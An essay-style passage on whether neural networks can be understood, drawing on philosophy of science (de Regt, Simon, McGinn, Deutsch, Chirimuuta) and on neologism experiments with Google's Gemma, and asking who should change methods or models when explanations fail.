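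De Regt also offers a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as many small moving particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt allows that a theory may be intelligible without passing this test.

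The early history of quantum mechanics, one of de Regt's cases, shows how much training matters. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues described atoms with matrices, tables of numbers with their own multiplication rules, which few physicists knew. The theory also offered no picture of an atom. A year later Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that used a wave equation, and physicists had long experience of waves. Many found his version much easier to use, although he soon showed that the two were mathematically equivalent. Physics students now learn about matrices early, so Heisenberg's version is no longer so forbidding. De Regt and Dieks (2003) write in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories pass the test for intelligibility can change over time.

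A theory can be easy to use and still be false. De Regt therefore also requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent, but a reviewer of his book objected that a made-up story could meet all these conditions. The explanation "This neuron detects cats and cars" was easy to use and fitted the pictures researchers had at the time. The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes whether people can use an explanation, which depends on their skills and preconceptions, from whether it is correct, which does not. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", and warns that preferring whatever is easiest to use can lead scientists away from the truth.

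Lillicrap and Kording hold that people can understand a network only if it can be compressed to about the size of a textbook. Thompson replies that a model one group of scientists finds unintelligible may not always seem so. She adds that neural networks are already becoming easier to use as explanations because researchers have better tools and clearer questions.

### Nearly separable parts

The system must matter too, since no training would let anyone summarise a million coin tosses exactly. In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, identified a kind of structure that makes complex systems manageable. He asked readers to imagine a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

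Suppose a building has ten rooms with ten cubicles each, all at different temperatures. The cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within minutes, but the rooms take days to even out. We can predict a cubicle's temperature a minute from now by studying only its room, and its temperature tomorrow from the ten room averages instead of all 100 cubicle temperatures. The building has 4,950 pairs of cubicles that could exchange heat, but if we treat the rooms as units, we have to consider only the 450 pairs that share a room and the 45 pairs of rooms.

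Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. If the strong connections ran between cubicles all over the building, this grouping would not help, and we might have to follow every pair of cubicles. He warned that important systems without a hierarchy of parts "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

Herbert Simon expected hierarchies to be common in nature because they are easier to build. In his parable, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to stop to answer the telephone. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit in hand. If the chance of an interruption is one in 100 for each part added, the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. This argument does not clearly apply to neural networks, because training adjusts all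 the weights a little at a time and no progress is lost between steps.

Simon also saw that the world might only appear hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand the rest of it. He thought real hierarchies were at least half the explanation. The same doubt applies to circuits in neural networks, because researchers are more likely to publish the ones they can isolate.

In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so a small influence can have a large effect. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the same problem. Thompson and Layzell's evolved circuit depended on such influences, since interfering with a cell that had no connected path to the output could badly disrupt the circuit. Which connections count as weak also depends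 on the question. For example, the walls between Simon's rooms hardly matter to a forecast for the next minute, but they determine the forecast for tomorrow.

### Minds that might lack the concept

Simon worried that understanding some systems would require too much knowledge and calculation. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) argued that people may also be unable to form the necessary concept. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. A monkey is presumably closed to the idea of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. Such a mind could be puzzled by how matter behaves but could never think of atoms.

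McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We find experiences when we look inward, but not their connection to the brain, and we find only things arranged in space when we look at the brain. We form scientific concepts by extending what we observe, as when we think of molecules as very small objects, so McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor study of the brain leads to the property that explains consciousness. More intelligence would not help a mind that formed its concepts in the same way. He allows that a very different kind of mind might solve the problem, in which case the closure is only relative to minds like ours.

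The argument assumes that our ways of forming concepts are fixed, and that we know them well enough to say which concepts they can't produce. Even if this is true of consciousness, it gives little reason for pessimism about artefacts. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection, and a neural network's operations are entirely mathematical. People who cannot explain such a network are more likely to have the problem that worried Simon.

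Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with being able to grasp it. Mathematicians can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they can't picture one. Similarly, science might produce a true theory of consciousness that nobody finds intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's evidence, such as the feeling that one's head is spinning, concerns only our ability to grasp a theory. This is a little unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, which also argues from the way people form concepts.

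Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that any assessment of what people can understand should include their tools as well as their brains. Instruments let people detect ultraviolet light, writing stores more than anyone can remember, and mathematics and computers let scientists model the climate. If alien scientists had visited the earth 40,000 years ago, they might have concluded that people would never understand curved space, because nothing in human evolution had prepared them for it. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Practice also improves intuition. Experts in quantum mechanics often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it, as de Regt's test requires.

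Boudry and colleagues therefore expect a limit on knowledge to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step harder than the last. They also say that anyone who declares a problem unsolvable must show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would bring people any closer to a solution. This optimism assumes that useful combinations will not run out, and that what people can do only with such help still counts as understanding. The first assumption is plausible but unproven, and increasing difficulty could still bring progress to a halt. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that human understanding may first reach its limits with very complex systems, such as brains.

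The physicist David Deutsch goes further, claiming that people can explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay about his ideas, quotes him as writing that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". The essay bases this on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one simple kind of computer, given enough time and memory, can do any computation that any other computer can. If people are universal in the same way, other minds could be faster than ours, but they could not have explanations that we could never follow.

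This argument depends on the premise that a mind able to carry out any computation can also understand any explanation. But a person could work through a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper without understanding why it gave its answer. Deutsch could say that explaining is more than calculating, but then the universality of computers no longer supports his claim. He also sets aside differences in speed and memory, as DYEL's *Universal explainers* points out. People lack the speed and memory to deal with a network of billions of weights, so even if Deutsch is right in principle, such a network is no easier to understand in practice.

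### Order that investigators put there

In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a summary of her book *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that scientists partly create the order they find in a system. Neuroscientists breed special laboratory animals, restrict what the animals do, and describe the results with models that deliberately leave things out, so they do not study the brain in its full complexity. She calls her view haptic realism because people who explore an object by touch learn about it by pressing and shaping it.

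Burnston's (2024) review, *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, describes one of Chirimuuta's examples. Neuroscientists identified "simple cells" in the visual system, which seemed to respond to fixed features in fixed parts of the scene. Critics complained that the researchers had found them mainly in animals that were anaesthetised or not behaving normally. The cells did respond in that way, but some of the simplicity may have come from the experimental conditions.

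Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, reports the philosopher Zoe Drayson's reply that how scientists arrive at a theory is a separate question from whether it is true of the world. Drayson also argues that someone who believes science describes the world as it is can accept very complicated theories, so the brain's complexity does not refute that belief.

Known artefacts give both sides some support. The adders in a chip add correctly whether or not anyone examines them, but the apparent tuning of some transistors to brightness was largely a product of Jonas and Kording's analysis. Chirimuuta's point also applies to the choice of what to study. People can treat a chip's voltages as 1s and 0s only because its designers followed rules that make this safe. Some of the best-explained neural networks are small ones that researchers trained on a single tidy task. Even an entirely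 correct explanation of such a network may provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a network that nobody had simplified in advance.

Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists who model the brain with large neural networks are relying on inventions that their makers no longer understand well. According to Burnston, she suggests that these neuroscientists might accept successful prediction as a kind of understanding. He objects that she seems to assume the networks are unintelligible, although many researchers are looking for shorter descriptions of them. Researchers have since described the main procedure of the Sokoban network, which supports his objection.

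### New words for a machine's concepts

If de Regt is right, better concepts can make a system intelligible without the system changing. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal language like the one engineers already had. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing language is inadequate for AI because machines divide up the world differently from people. It recommends neologisms, or new words. A good word leaves out enough detail to be useful in many situations but keeps enough to be informative, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming they already understand what it names. Researchers will be tempted to call a neuron that roughly tracks positive and negative feeling a "sentiment neuron", but a new name would remind them that it may not match the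 human idea of sentiment.

One objection is that people can describe any concept in existing words, if necessary at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept this but compare doing so to defining the word "house" every time you mention one.

They tested the idea on Google's language model Gemma. They added a new word, used it in requests, and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the word until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted. In one test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Using a new word for variety in the request greatly improved its chances.

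Another word was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. The researchers trained the word on answers the model had scored high or low. When they used it to ask for extremely good answers, the model scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The model refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for an "extremely not good" answer, and the answers it had scored lowest were often refusals. People could therefore learn a little about the model's standards from the word.

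In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word with its description. The descriptions worked nearly as well, at 83%, but some were poor. The description of a word that made the model overuse "like" achieved only 32%.

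They also asked the model for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to a person, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

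These experiments are better evidence that new words help people control a model than that they help people understand it. Most of the words stood for things that people could already name, such as flattery. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from knowing what it means. In earlier cases, too, the concepts that investigators lacked were mostly old. Mathematicians had known about powers modulo a prime for centuries before Nguyen used them to explain multiplication networks. New words seem more necessary for unfamiliar ideas such as AlphaZero's in chess, which grandmasters partly learned from examples without anyone naming them.

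### When AI agents find the explanation

The word "lack" also raises a problem when people delegate research to AI agents, because a description can pass a machine-run test and still make no sense to a person. If one agent explains a network and another confirms the explanation, it is unclear whether anyone understands the network.

In the easiest case, people can follow the result. Efe and colleagues' agents turned unlabelled gates into readable code, and a prover checked that the code behaved like the original circuit. An engineer who can use that code to say what the circuit will do understands the circuit just as well as if a colleague had written the code, because understanding an explanation does not depend on who found it.

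People can sometimes confirm that an explanation is correct without being able to use it themselves. Suppose agents produce a million-line account of a network, and a trustworthy program proves that it matches the network on every input. People would then have what Boudry and colleagues call representational access, but not imaginative understanding. They could safely rely on the account for some purposes, but they would need a machine to predict anything from it.

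Boudry and colleagues argue that a group can understand what none of its members could understand alone. Probably no physicist knows every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Each part of the physics presumably makes sense to at least one person, who can explain it to others and notice mistakes. This may not be true when a team of people and AI agents studies a network. If no person understands a large part of the agents' account, the comparison with physics supports saying that the team understands the network, but not that people do.

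People can test how much of the understanding is their own. After studying the agents' explanation, they could try to predict how the network will behave in new conditions without consulting the agents. The researchers could also include some false explanations, as a negative control, and see whether people reject them. People who fail both tests may still find the agents useful, as a driver can use a car without knowing how the engine works. That may be enough for finding a recipe, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the agents are reliable.

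### Which side can change

The mathematician John Casti suggested that complexity is more a property of the interaction between a system and whoever deals with it than of the system itself. On a similar view of understanding, a system is intelligible to certain investigators, for a certain question, if they can find and use a description of it that is accurate enough to answer the question, given their skills, tools and time.

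If this is right, changing only the methods or only the system should sometimes turn failure into success. Both have happened. With new methods, Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the same language model. Cammarata used the same new tools on two versions of an image-recognition network and found the deep layers much easier to interpret in the version with a modernised architecture. Success also depends on the question being asked. Nobody can shorten the exact record of a million coin tosses, but "about half were heads" is a good answer to someone who asks only for the proportion.

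Under the definition, understanding is not a matter of opinion, because whether a description is accurate enough depends on the system and the question, however clear it seems to readers. A system may still be intelligible to no one, since for some questions every accurate description may be too long for any person to use.

"The method is at fault" then means that the investigators could have understood the same system with different tools, concepts or training. "The artefact is at fault" means that no change open to them would have been enough, though they might have understood a different system that did the same job. Both claims depend on which changes are allowed. If these include every tool that anyone might ever invent, blaming the artefact requires the kind of proof that Boudry and colleagues demanded from McGinn. Blaming the artefact is much easier to justify if the changes include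 only what a team can do this year, but a claim justified that way may be false by next year.

The right response to a failed explanation depends partly on who is investigating. A neuroscientist can't redesign the brain, so has to look for better methods. A company that trains an AI model can also change the model, perhaps by choosing an architecture whose neurons are easier to interpret. An outside inspector who receives the finished model can't change it and, like the neuroscientist, has to look for better methods. So even if the company and the inspector agree on every fact about a failed explanation, the company could be right to retrain the model while the inspector looks for a better method.
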